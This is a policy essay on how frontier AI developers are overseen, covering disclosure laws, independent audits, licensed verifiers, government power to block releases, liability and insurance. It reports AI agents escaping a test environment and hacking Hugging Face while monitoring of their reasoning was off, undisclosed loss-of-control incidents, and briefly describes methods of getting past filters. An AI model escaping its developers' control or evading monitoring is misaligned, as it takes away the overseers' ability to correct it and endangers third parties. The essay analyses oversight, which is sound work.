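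The older laws allow Bonta to ask for more than fines, and he wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. The fines are $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so they would be large only if the court counted a great many violations. OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports published since July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

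OpenAI allegedly told investigators that it had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If the July break-in was not reportable under SB 53, many of the other incidents probably weren't either, so OpenAI may have been legally allowed to leave them out. The state got the larger number by investigating. This is a serious gap in a law whose main purpose is to produce evidence, although the legislature could narrow it by lowering the threshold for reports.

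### Confidential details and expert readers

Some of the information needed to judge a safety plan should stay secret. Publishing exactly how a developer's classifiers recognise dangerous questions about viruses, for example, would help people get past them. SB 53 therefore lets companies redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A company must describe what kind of material it has removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. But outsiders can't tell from the redacted version whether the company removed a security measure or something that would embarrass it.

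Companies may also fight disclosure in court. *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) describes a lawsuit against another California law, which requires only high-level summaries of training data. xAI argues that the law violates the US Constitution by taking its trade secrets and compelling it to speak. If those arguments succeeded, SB 53 might be vulnerable too.

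Even the unredacted parts need expert readers. Few people can tell whether the result of Anthropic's bioweapons trial should reassure them.

Supporters can reply that a plan needs only a few good readers. The Midas Project made its accusation without any power to demand documents. Journalists, rival companies and the developer's own staff can also compare a company's promises with what they see it do. Officials can read material that the public can't, including the incident reports that companies send to the state, which are exempt from public records requests.

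This approach works when outsiders can see the relevant conduct. If a company promises a particular safeguard at release and then releases the model without it, somebody may notice. But nobody outside OpenAI could have learned from its published documents that the July test environment had holes in it. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say that the approach "empowers government bodies to verify industry claims". Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the Act "provides no systematic way to verify compliance" and makes enforcement depend on press reports, tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

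The advocacy group's description of the Act is more accurate. The state receives summaries that the company has written, and SB 53 gives no official a right to inspect the tests behind them. The attorney general can issue a subpoena, but usually only after something has gone wrong, and the answers may reveal little. Bonta says in his complaint that OpenAI responded to his subpoenas with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. Four months after the break-in, California was still arguing about access to basic facts.

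### Weak plans

A company can also comply with SB 53 by publishing an undemanding plan and following it. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that the Act amounts to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. The penalties may even encourage vague plans. A developer can be fined for breaking a promise to stop training when a model crosses a precise threshold, but the attorney general has very little to enforce if the developer promised only to "consider appropriate measures." Company lawyers may therefore advise their clients to promise less.

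Defenders of the Act reply that the framework must address a fixed list of subjects, so a company with nothing to say about one of them, such as the risks of internal use, must reveal that publicly. Customers and investors can then compare it with its rivals. Brookings notes that much of SB 53 codifies what the major companies already claim to do, and suggests that such documents may come to be expected in procurement and fundraising. Defenders also argue that without a legal duty, a company that kept its promises could lose ground to one that quietly dropped them. SB 53 makes dropping them riskier, which has some value even if the promises are modest.

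Bennear's study of factories offers some support for legally required plans. But a weak AI safety plan might look fine for years because the disaster it fails to guard against has not happened yet.

Supporters can also argue that a weak plan is useful evidence. If most developers publish serious thresholds and one publishes vague principles, legislators learn where a minimum standard is needed and roughly what it could require. This is a fair answer if legislators then write the standard. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California faces in implementing the Act. Requiring detail would rule out the vaguest plans, but a detailed plan can still be bad, and to reject it an official would need enough expertise to overrule the company that wrote it.

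## The case for independent outside auditors

Supporters of outside audits think that independent experts with access to a developer's confidential records could judge what the public and most officials cannot. Miles Brundage and colleagues make the fullest case for this view in *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026. Brundage, who led the paper, used to work at OpenAI and co-founded AVERI, a think tank that promotes such audits. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he argues that people who see AI as a normal technology should want audits too, because companies should not check their own work whether or not that view is right.

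### Why auditors need confidential records

Suppose a system card reports that a model refused 98% of dangerous requests. Brundage and colleagues point out that public documents rarely give exact test conditions, or enough detail to tell whether the result would hold in ordinary use. Readers also can't tell whether the company softened or left out its worst results. Publishing more would only partly solve this, since some details have to stay confidential.

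The company's own staff can see everything, but they work for a business that may lose money when it delays a release. Safety teams can face pressure to test less, or to approve a model early to meet a deadline. Even without such pressure, members of a close team may keep their doubts to themselves. This may be why staff at OpenAI let the hacking test continue after the alert of June 27, or they may have made a mistake that an outsider would have made too.

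Other industries have dealt with this problem by letting an outsider see confidential information and publish only a conclusion. Financial auditors read a company's internal accounts, and security firms break into clients' systems with permission and report the weaknesses they find. Brundage and colleagues treat the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning about letting companies check themselves, because they think regulators let Boeing certify too much of its own work. They also concede that auditing can fail badly. They cite Enron and Wirecard, which both had auditors, to show what can happen when auditors get most of their income from a few large clients.

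An accountant can confirm a cash balance by asking the bank, but an AI auditor has no similar way to confirm that a model will behave well next year. Auditors will therefore be more reliable when checking what a company has done than when predicting how its models will behave.

An auditor who works with several developers can also spot a weakness they share, and customers and insurers can rely on one audit instead of each investigating the model. But audits work best if most developers take part. Otherwise, careful companies spend money and time on audits while their careless rivals save both.

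When Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field in December 2025, most outside evaluators had no more access than an ordinary user. Developers could influence the timing and scope of the deeper assessments and what the evaluators published. Brundage and colleagues concluded that frontier AI auditing, as they defined it, did not yet exist.

### Four assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how certain an auditor can be of its conclusions, not how safe the company is. An auditor could conclude with very high assurance that a developer's safeguards are terrible.

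| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | What it can rule out | Readiness (January 2026 forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with filters on and off; a few internal documents | Private tests for dangerous capabilities; some attempts to break safeguards; interviews with key staff | Glaring faults in that system, if the company's statements are true | Available now |
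| 2. Moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the workings of key models; samples of training and test logs; records of decisions and past incidents | Repeating some of the company's tests; extensive attacks; interviews across departments | Carelessness, cherry-picked results and gaps between policy and practice, in the areas examined | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3. High | Several years | Full access to all models, relevant staff and internal messages about safety | Continuous automated monitoring; review of major decisions as they happen | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Possibly early 2027, with significant investment |
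| 4. Very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, computing hardware and physical sites, as well as everything above | Several independent teams; unannounced inspections; tests of chips for tampering | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Possibly late 2027, with significant investment |

The paper recommends level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Level 4 is meant for cases where each side assumes the other will cheat, such as an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China. If level 4 became workable, it would weaken the argument that American developers can't accept limits because nobody could check whether China was following the same limits.

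To see how the first two levels differ, suppose a developer claims that its filters block requests for help with making weapons. A level 1 auditor might have three weeks to test this. She writes dangerous questions that the company has never seen and sends them to the system with the filters on, then with the filters off. The comparison shows how much protection the filters add. If the model refuses 90 out of 100 questions without them, they only have to catch the other ten. She then tries to get past the filters, for instance by translating a request or splitting it across several messages. If she fails, she can report that she found no reliable way through in three weeks of testing.

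She would still be taking the company's word for a lot. Customers might be using a version with weaker filters, or a large client might have negotiated an exemption.

A level 2 auditor would spend months on the same claim. He first compares statistical patterns in the models' outputs to confirm that he is testing the model customers get. He then repeats a sample of the company's own filter tests and reads the logs to see whether the company ran ten tests and reported the best three. He also reads the records of past failures and asks staff in several departments how they decide to change a filter. He might find that the filters work well but that engineers once switched them off for two days without telling the safety team, which outside testing would not have revealed. He still assumes that the areas he sampled are typical and that nobody is deliberately deceiving him, so he could miss a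 secret version with no filters.

It is unclear whether anyone has completed a level 2 audit, although the forecast date has passed. The outside investigation at OpenAI in August had unusual access, but it fell well short of level 2 because it lasted six days and covered one incident. The White House accord sets no minimum assurance level, so a signatory could keep its promise by hiring an auditor for three weeks of level 1 work.

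A level 1 audit would probably not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, since the auditor would have examined only one system, most likely a product. A level 2 auditor might have noticed that OpenAI's system for checking models' reasoning was not running on the hacking tests, but only if those tests were in the sample. A level 3 auditor would have had the best chance, because they would have had access to staff messages about safety from late May onwards. But they would still have had to understand what the messages meant, which OpenAI's own staff did not.

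Brundage and colleagues estimate, "with very high uncertainty", that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. Levels 3 and 4 could cost several million dollars a year. Illinois requires audits only of companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so a $1 million audit would cost them less than 0.2% of their revenue. These companies may have more trouble finding enough qualified auditors than paying them.

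### A market in licensed verifiers

Brundage and colleagues want private organisations to do most of the auditing under government supervision. They argue that governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists, and that no single institution should control all oversight of AI. Other proposals would go further and create a market in licensed private regulators.

LawAI's essay *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* criticizes this approach and describes its main versions. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, calls hers "regulatory markets". Under her version, the government licenses private regulators and holds them to safety standards, and developers must pay the regulators for oversight. Dean Ball, a policy writer, calls his version "private governance" and compares it to bank supervision. Fathom, a non-profit, has turned Ball's version into model legislation, in which the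 private regulators are independent verification organizations, or IVOs.

Suppose the government requires that no model give a novice meaningful help in making a biological weapon. One IVO might test for this with human volunteers, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. Another might develop a cheaper automated test. Developers choose which IVO to use, and the government revokes an IVO's licence if its work is bad. Fathom praises this design because it "does not freeze a single testing method into statute". The design therefore answers one of the better arguments for self-governance, that laws lock in tests which soon become useless.

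But competition could also reward leniency, because a developer that picks and pays its own verifier has a reason to pick a lenient one. This is LawAI's main objection, and it would rather require developers to buy liability insurance. Supporters rely on the threat of losing a licence to prevent this, which works only if the government can tell a lax verifier from a good one. A lax verifier, like a weak safety plan, could have a clean record for years, and detecting the problem would take much of the expertise that the scheme was meant to spare the government from needing.

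The advocates of audits and of IVOs overlap. Ball co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, and he and Hadfield both advise AVERI. Fathom helps fund AVERI, although Brundage says that no single donor provides most of its money.

### State laws on who may audit

California's SB 813 began as the boldest attempt to create such a market. The bill became law on September 9, 2026, according to the legislative record in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), although LawAI writes that it failed. The original plan did fail. It would have had the attorney general designate private bodies, for renewable three-year terms, to certify AI models and withdraw certificates from models that no longer met their requirements. If a certified model injured someone, courts would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise.

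Legislators removed that presumption and replaced the attorney general's role with a new state commission. The commission was to write two sets of standards by July 2026, one for minimum compliance with state law and a more demanding one for advanced safety. Legislators later dropped the commission and its standards as well.

The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to develop criteria for designating IVOs. The agency must consider whether applicants have enough technical expertise and are independent of the companies they assess. It must also develop procedures for suspending an IVO for reasons such as misleading reports or poor cybersecurity. Applicants propose their own tests and methods. The law does not require any developer to hire an IVO. If someone sues over harm from a model, an audit that met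 a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

A companion law, AB 1405, deals with auditors more generally. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open a public register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, and from then on nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" audit without registering. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. The agency can investigate auditors, remove them from the register and refer them to the attorney general. The legislature also softened this law before passing it. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, but the final law bars them from seeking or accepting one during the audit.

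California has therefore decided to regulate auditors of frontier developers before requiring those developers to be audited. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required annual audits, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), but that requirement was removed.

Connecticut has kept more of the IVO model. LawAI reports that a law enacted there in spring 2026 sets up a multi-year pilot in which the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs. Certification by one of them would help a company defend itself in court but would not protect it completely. This gives companies a reason to volunteer, which California's law mostly lacks. According to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, Virginia's HB 797 only requires a legislative commission to study IVO licensing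 and recommend a bill, which legislators could take up in early 2027.

### Laws that would make audits compulsory

Illinois was the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, in July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. Most of the Act resembles California's SB 53, but from January 1, 2028, large frontier developers must also hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

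Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as the state senate passed it, the auditor may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company can require the auditor to read sensitive documents on company premises without taking notes. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor reports on whether the company has substantially complied, explains any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls in detail. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

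This fixes part of the problem with California's approach, because someone outside the company will have looked at the records. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended. But the audit tests compliance with the Act, which still lets the developer write its own plan, so a company with a vague plan could pass every year.

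The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would go further on this point. It would require "very large frontier developers" to undergo continuing assessment by licensed IVOs, which would judge whether the companies' frameworks adequately reduce catastrophic risk, according to BillTrack50. An IVO could therefore fail a company for an inadequate framework, even if the company followed it fully. The secretary of commerce could also suspend the development or release of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

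In exchange, the bill would override state laws that impose new duties on developers in areas such as auditing and incident reporting. It could therefore displace the Illinois audit before it begins or within its first two years. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office announced the bill on July 23 in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in committee, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the next Congress begins on January 3, 2027.

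California may also make audits compulsory. On December 7, 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act, or ASSURE Act. Two advocacy groups, Secure AI Project and Encode AI, are co-sponsors (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act*, 2026). The bill would place outside auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development (Washenko, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, 2026). It would also let state officials halt a model's training in an emergency, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in AIAIAI.FYI's *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (2026).

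The bill's coverage of development matters because the model that caused most of the damage in July was never going to be a product. In *RTFB*, a commentary on the bill's text, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly endorses the bill and says it brings SB 53 "closer to what it should have been in the first place", though he expects legislators to fix some technical problems. The federal government could still block the bill. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) notes that a draft federal law would override state laws on AI model development for three years, which could conflict with some of California's new proposals.

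### What auditors would measure against

The most serious objection to compulsory audits is that nobody has agreed on what makes a developer safe. Accountants have detailed rules for what counts as revenue, but AI auditors have no comparable rules for what counts as an adequate test or an acceptable risk. In a letter quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". They complained that it lacked standard procedures, rules of professional conduct for auditors and the resources for complex audits.

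The groups are largely right about the standards, although they represent companies that auditors would examine. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but few exist for frontier AI. According to the Transparency Coalition, the only generally recognised framework for managing AI risk is a voluntary one that the US standards agency, NIST, released in 2023. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of assessment organisations, has produced a first standard, AEF-1. Brundage, whose colleagues helped write it, calls it an early "bronze standard" and wants a more detailed and ambitious "gold standard".

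Auditors can do a good deal without an agreed standard for how much risk is acceptable. They can check facts, such as whether a company ran the tests it reported or whether customers get the filters it described. They can also check whether the company follows its own safety framework.

Outside auditors can also review a company's reasoning. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that outside evaluators read the full version of a developer's risk report and publish a review saying whether the analysis was rigorous, whether the company had good reasons for its redactions, and whether they disagreed about the level of risk. This is closer to peer review than to accounting. METR has already done a similar review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, which Brundage and colleagues count among the first level 1 audits. Such reviews would help with one of the problems in SB 53,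 since an outsider would know whether a redaction protected a security measure or concealed something embarrassing to the company.

In 2024 Anthropic itself thought it was too early for binding standards. It argued that third-party testing would probably become a legal requirement, but that nobody yet knew which standards would work, and that the way to find out was to try some. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted the law to require testing by a qualified third party and to let the government block the release of models that failed, because he believed the risks had arrived. So the disagreement is partly about whether standards have to come before audits or can develop out of them, and how long it is safe to wait.

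An earlier version of California's SB 813 would have had a seven-member commission write standards first. The Chamber of Commerce opposed that version unless legislators amended it, arguing that seven people could not have the expertise to set standards for every industry that uses AI. The Chamber pointed to established standards organisations, which bring together thousands of experts over many years. Their process would probably produce better standards, but frontier models change a great deal in a few months. The enacted law instead requires working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and the groups' findings go to the legislature.

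Even a good auditor can't settle how much risk is acceptable. In Anthropic's bioweapons trial, a level 2 auditor could check the scoring, recalculate the margin of error and confirm that the company set its limit for acceptable added risk before it saw the results. But there is no accepted standard for whether that limit should have been a multiple of 2.8, as Anthropic chose, or 2 or 1.5. A licensed verifier would have to judge that under the FRONTIER Act, while the developer would still choose the limit under the Illinois Act.

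## The case for government examination, liability and insurance

An outside auditor who concludes that a model is dangerous can usually only report it. Supporters of a fourth position think private checks need government backing. Some want a government body that can test models and block the release of those that fail. Others want the law to hold developers liable for the harm they cause and require them to carry insurance to cover it. The proposals are compatible, and some people favour both.

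### A power to block a release

One of the more detailed proposals comes from a developer. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft, which the US Federal Aviation Administration tests before they can carry passengers and can ground afterwards. He wants a qualified third party, such as a government agency or a licensed private auditor, to test every model above a certain computing threshold. The government could then block or reverse the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. This power would cover only four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

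Amodei previously favoured transparency laws. He writes that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability, settled whether the risks were real, and that stricter rules than these may become necessary, perhaps soon.

In an accompanying legislative proposal, Anthropic (2026) describes how the power could work. An agency would read the developer's risk reports and an independent evaluator's review of them. It could act in four situations:

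- The developer has not completed or published the required documents.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe that the safeguards did not remove.

The agency could seek a fine, or a ban on releasing further models until the developer had fixed the problem. In extreme cases it could seek limits on a model already in use. Suppose an evaluator finds that a new model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon and that users can easily get past its filters. The agency would ask a court to restrict the model. If the danger were imminent, a temporary order could take effect before the court ruled and lapse after a set period unless the court upheld it. A developer that complied with all of this could still be sued.

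Anthropic presents the limits on the agency as options. One of them, which it calls "cabined discretion", would weaken the agency's power considerably by preventing it from acting on its own assessment of the risk. This would restrain an official with a grudge against a company, but it would also force the agency to allow a release when a qualified evaluator with good access had wrongly cleared the model.

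Americans for Responsible Innovation would give officials a larger role. They would examine each covered developer from the outset, test its models, inspect its practices and decide whether its safety framework was adequate. Approved private assurers could take over some of this work later, but the group insists in its principles for federal law that "no arrangement of private assurers can ever substitute for" the government's authority to act. OpenAI has proposed a much milder plan, in which the evaluator could not block a release, as the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out.

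### What governments can already do

The European Union already has much of this power. Since August 2026 the AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Office can demand documents from a developer. If those are not enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate a large-scale risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, who may ask for access to the source code. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

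The fines are also much larger than those in American state laws. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with $20 billion in revenue could face a fine of up to $600 million, compared with $1 million for a violation of California's SB 53. However, developers do not need the AI Office's approval before a release, so a dangerous model could reach users before the Office acts. The Act also excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it probably would not have covered OpenAI's research model in July.

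The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are government testers with expertise but little power. They test models before release by agreement with the developers, and neither can stop a release. Their work has still been useful. In 2025 OpenAI reported that the US centre had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. The flaws could have let an attacker take control of the computers the agent was using. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

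An executive order has since set up a wider system of government review before release in the United States, but that system is also voluntary. The administration announced in August 2026 that it had finished the framework for these reviews. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration did not disclose the framework's contents or when companies would start using it.

### The Senate bill blocked in September

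On September 29, 2026, the day of the White House accord, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, proposed making government review compulsory. His Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers would have to put safety plans in place and give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

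Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if any senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). He said the bill would give too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted a federal law to address the "patchwork" of state laws, and warned against legislating hastily.

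Cruz does not reject government power altogether. He has been working on a separate bill with the Republican majority leader, John Thune, and a Democrat, Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that their draft would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophe, and would let the government block some releases. Companies could challenge a decision in federal court. The negotiators had not agreed on how much power the government should have or who should run the tests. The talks had stalled by the end of September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

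Josh Hawley, another Republican, also supports mandatory testing before release. Both parties therefore contain people who would let officials stop a model, and they disagree mostly about which officials should decide and whose evidence they should use. But state legislatures have not gone far toward such powers either. CSIS reviewed bills up to June 2026 and found that the most demanding ones had failed, while modest ones that resembled existing industry practice had become law.

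### Expertise, political pressure and delay

The first difficulty with government examination is that officials may not know enough. Amodei concedes that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions. Staff at the British and American institutes partly answered this concern by finding flaws that a developer had missed, but finding a flaw in a product is easier than deciding whether a whole developer is safe. The Institute for Security and Technology writes that most of what OpenAI's proposed system would need does not exist yet, including definitions of dangerous thresholds and institutions to assess them. A government examiner would need these definitions and institutions too.

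Political pressure could make officials too harsh or too lenient. In one abrupt intervention, on June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models worldwide within hours. The department cited an undisclosed security concern, which later descriptions attributed to a narrow "jailbreak", a way of getting around a model's safeguards. The department lifted the restrictions after 18 days of private negotiations with Anthropic.

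Five Democratic senators, whose letter appears in the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), accepted that the concern might have been real. They objected that companies could not tell what standard the government was applying or how to contest its decision. They also warned that such uncertainty would drive customers to Chinese models, and noted that one Chinese lab's share price roughly doubled after the order. (One company's share price shows what investors expected, which may not be what customers did.)

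This episode shows how an official can misuse a power to withdraw models, but it also shows that the US government already has that power under an export-control law written for other purposes. A new statute could require the government to give reasons, treat companies alike and answer to a court.

Such rules would do less to prevent leniency. When reporters asked Trump why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, he replied, "Because they're outstanding people." An administration that takes this view could choose not to use its power to block releases. Supporters can reply that the next administration would still have that power, and that a legal duty to test would at least produce a record of what officials had decided to ignore.

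Delay is harder to assess. Officials who received a model 45 days before release could work alongside the developer's own testers, which might add little time. But the wait could become much longer if the agency had too few staff or kept asking for more tests. In his essay, Amodei lists drugs with cars and aircraft as examples to follow in regulating AI, but he also complains that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process. A frontier model would be obsolete long before a review of that length ended.

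A power limited to releases would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in either. To prevent a similar incident, officials would need authority over development, which the FRONTIER Act and California's proposed ASSURE Act would partly provide.

### Making developers pay

Liability does not require the government to decide in advance whether a model is safe. The developer chooses its own precautions and pays if they fail. Liability also applies to internal testing as much as to public release.

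Existing American law does some of this, but an essay in Noema argues that it leaves a large gap. Under generally applicable law, developers are liable only if they skip well-established precautions that the injured party can prove would have prevented the harm. Few precautions are well established in a field this new. Hugging Face, for example, might have to show that OpenAI neglected a standard way of isolating its tests. OpenAI could answer that nobody knew about the flaws that let the models out.

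Strict liability would remove that defence. A developer would have to pay for certain harms no matter how careful it had been, which would give it a reason to look for precautions that are not yet standard. Trout (2024) argues that developers should bear this liability alone for the largest risks, mainly because they can prevent the harm most cheaply.

### Harms larger than a company's assets

Even strict liability cannot make a company pay more than it has. Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" when it could not afford the damages a court might order it to pay. Suppose a developer worth $200 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing $2 trillion of harm, and could halve that chance by spending $5 billion a year on a precaution.

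| | Everyone | The company |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the disaster happens | $2 trillion | $200 billion |
| Expected yearly loss at a 1% chance | $20 billion | $2 billion |
| Expected yearly loss at a 0.5% chance | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| Saving from the precaution | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| Saving minus the $5 billion cost | $5 billion gain | $4 billion loss |

The company declines the precaution, although society would be $5 billion a year better off with it. A precaution makes financial sense for a company only if it costs less than the reduction in the chance of disaster multiplied by the harm or the company's assets, whichever is smaller. Here the precaution costs $5 billion and reduces the chance by half a percentage point, so the company would need more than $1 trillion in assets to justify it.

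OpenAI's reported valuation of about $1.4 trillion is above that level, but a valuation reflects what investors expect the company to earn, and much of it would vanish after a catastrophe, before the victims could collect. Competition between developers makes the problem worse.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts correct for this by awarding extra damages in smaller cases that could have been much worse. In the example, the company avoids paying for $1.8 trillion of the harm, an expected $18 billion a year. If smaller accidents with the same cause happened about once a year, a court could add $18 billion to the damages each time. The July break-in is the sort of case he has in mind, since it did limited damage but involved models escaping their developer's control. However, the right amount would be very hard to calculate, because a court would have to estimate the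 probability of a disaster that has never happened.

A further proposal, from Oxford Law Blogs (2025), would make rival developers share liability for one another's catastrophic failures. Five companies like the one in the example would together have $1 trillion at stake, and each would have a reason to monitor the others. They might set up a mutual insurance fund, as many large American law firms have done. The main objection is that a careful company could go bankrupt because of a careless rival it had no power to stop.

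### Insurers with their own money at stake

Compulsory insurance would bring in more money and give insurers an interest in preventing losses. The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) prefers it to licensed private auditors because an insurer that underestimates a risk has to pay the claim from its own capital.

The insurer could charge a careless developer more, or refuse to cover it, which would keep it from operating if the law required cover. It would also have reasons to help after selling the policy. As a post from the Institute for Law & AI explains, car insurers offer safety training, use devices that record how people drive, and have invested in research on better headlights, because fewer accidents mean fewer claims. An AI insurer could likewise give a discount for better-isolated test environments and ask for proof that monitoring was running on every dangerous test. (The post's author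 works for a company that insures AI.)

But an insurer's capital is limited too. An insurer with $50 billion can lose no more than that, whether the disaster costs $100 billion or $2 trillion. In the example above, the law would have to require more than $800 billion of cover before the $5 billion precaution paid for itself, and no insurer could credibly promise that much. With $50 billion of cover, the company and its insurer would together gain at most $1.25 billion a year from halving the risk, compared with $1 billion for the company alone. Compulsory insurance should therefore do much more to prevent moderate accidents than the worst ones, unless the same precautions prevent both.

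### Risks that insurers cannot price

To set a premium, an insurer must estimate how often losses happen and how large they are. Cyber insurance shows how hard this can be in a new field. Organisations used to hide most attacks for fear of lawsuits and damage to their reputations, according to another post from the Institute for Law & AI. At first, insurers covered little besides data breaches, for which they had some data because state laws required companies to report them. Even after insurers had built up their own records, past losses were a poor guide to future ones because attackers kept changing their methods.

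Frontier AI has both problems, because models change every few months and the worst harms have no loss history. Incident reports under SB 53 are exempt from public records requests, so an insurer could not use them unless the developer or the state agreed to share them. Compulsory insurance would therefore depend partly on disclosure, the approach its supporters hoped it would improve on.

Many insurers have excluded AI from their policies. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* mainly concerns businesses that use AI, but its explanation also applies to developers. Insurers can't see which models a client is running or whether its claimed safeguards exist, so they can't tell good risks from bad ones or notice when a client becomes careless because it has insurance. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and CSIS writes that even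 then insurers never developed a way to verify clients' security well enough to improve it.

If the law made insurance compulsory and no insurer would sell it, the requirement would amount to a ban on frontier development. Some critics of the industry might welcome a ban, but a legislature should decide that openly. To bring in more capital, AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds, which pay investors a high return but cost them their money if a specified disaster happens. Regulators could require developers to issue these bonds, but investors would still have to agree on a price for a risk that insurers find too uncertain.

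CSIS suggests that the federal government should back the insurance market by covering catastrophic losses. Doing this for free would subsidise the riskiest developers. Trout instead proposes requiring every developer above a certain computing threshold to join a government scheme and pay a fee based on how much risk it creates. The government would collect the fees directly, so it could reward precautions without relying on an insurer to pass the incentive on.

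This brings back the problem of expertise, since officials would have to estimate each developer's risk to set its fee. Trout acknowledges that governments are themselves judgment-proof against existential risks, meaning disasters that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future. Nobody could collect compensation after such a disaster, so developers would need an incentive other than the prospect of paying damages to prevent it.

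## Do companies keep voluntary safety promises?

Frontier developers have kept many of their voluntary safety promises, particularly easy ones such as publishing what a new model can do. They have a worse record on promises that could slow them down or reduce their sales. A basic weakness of this evidence is that outside researchers can usually count only what a company has published about itself.

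### The 2023 White House commitments

In 2023 fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments included attacking their own models to find flaws (red-teaming), protecting unreleased models from theft, and reporting publicly on what their models could and could not do.

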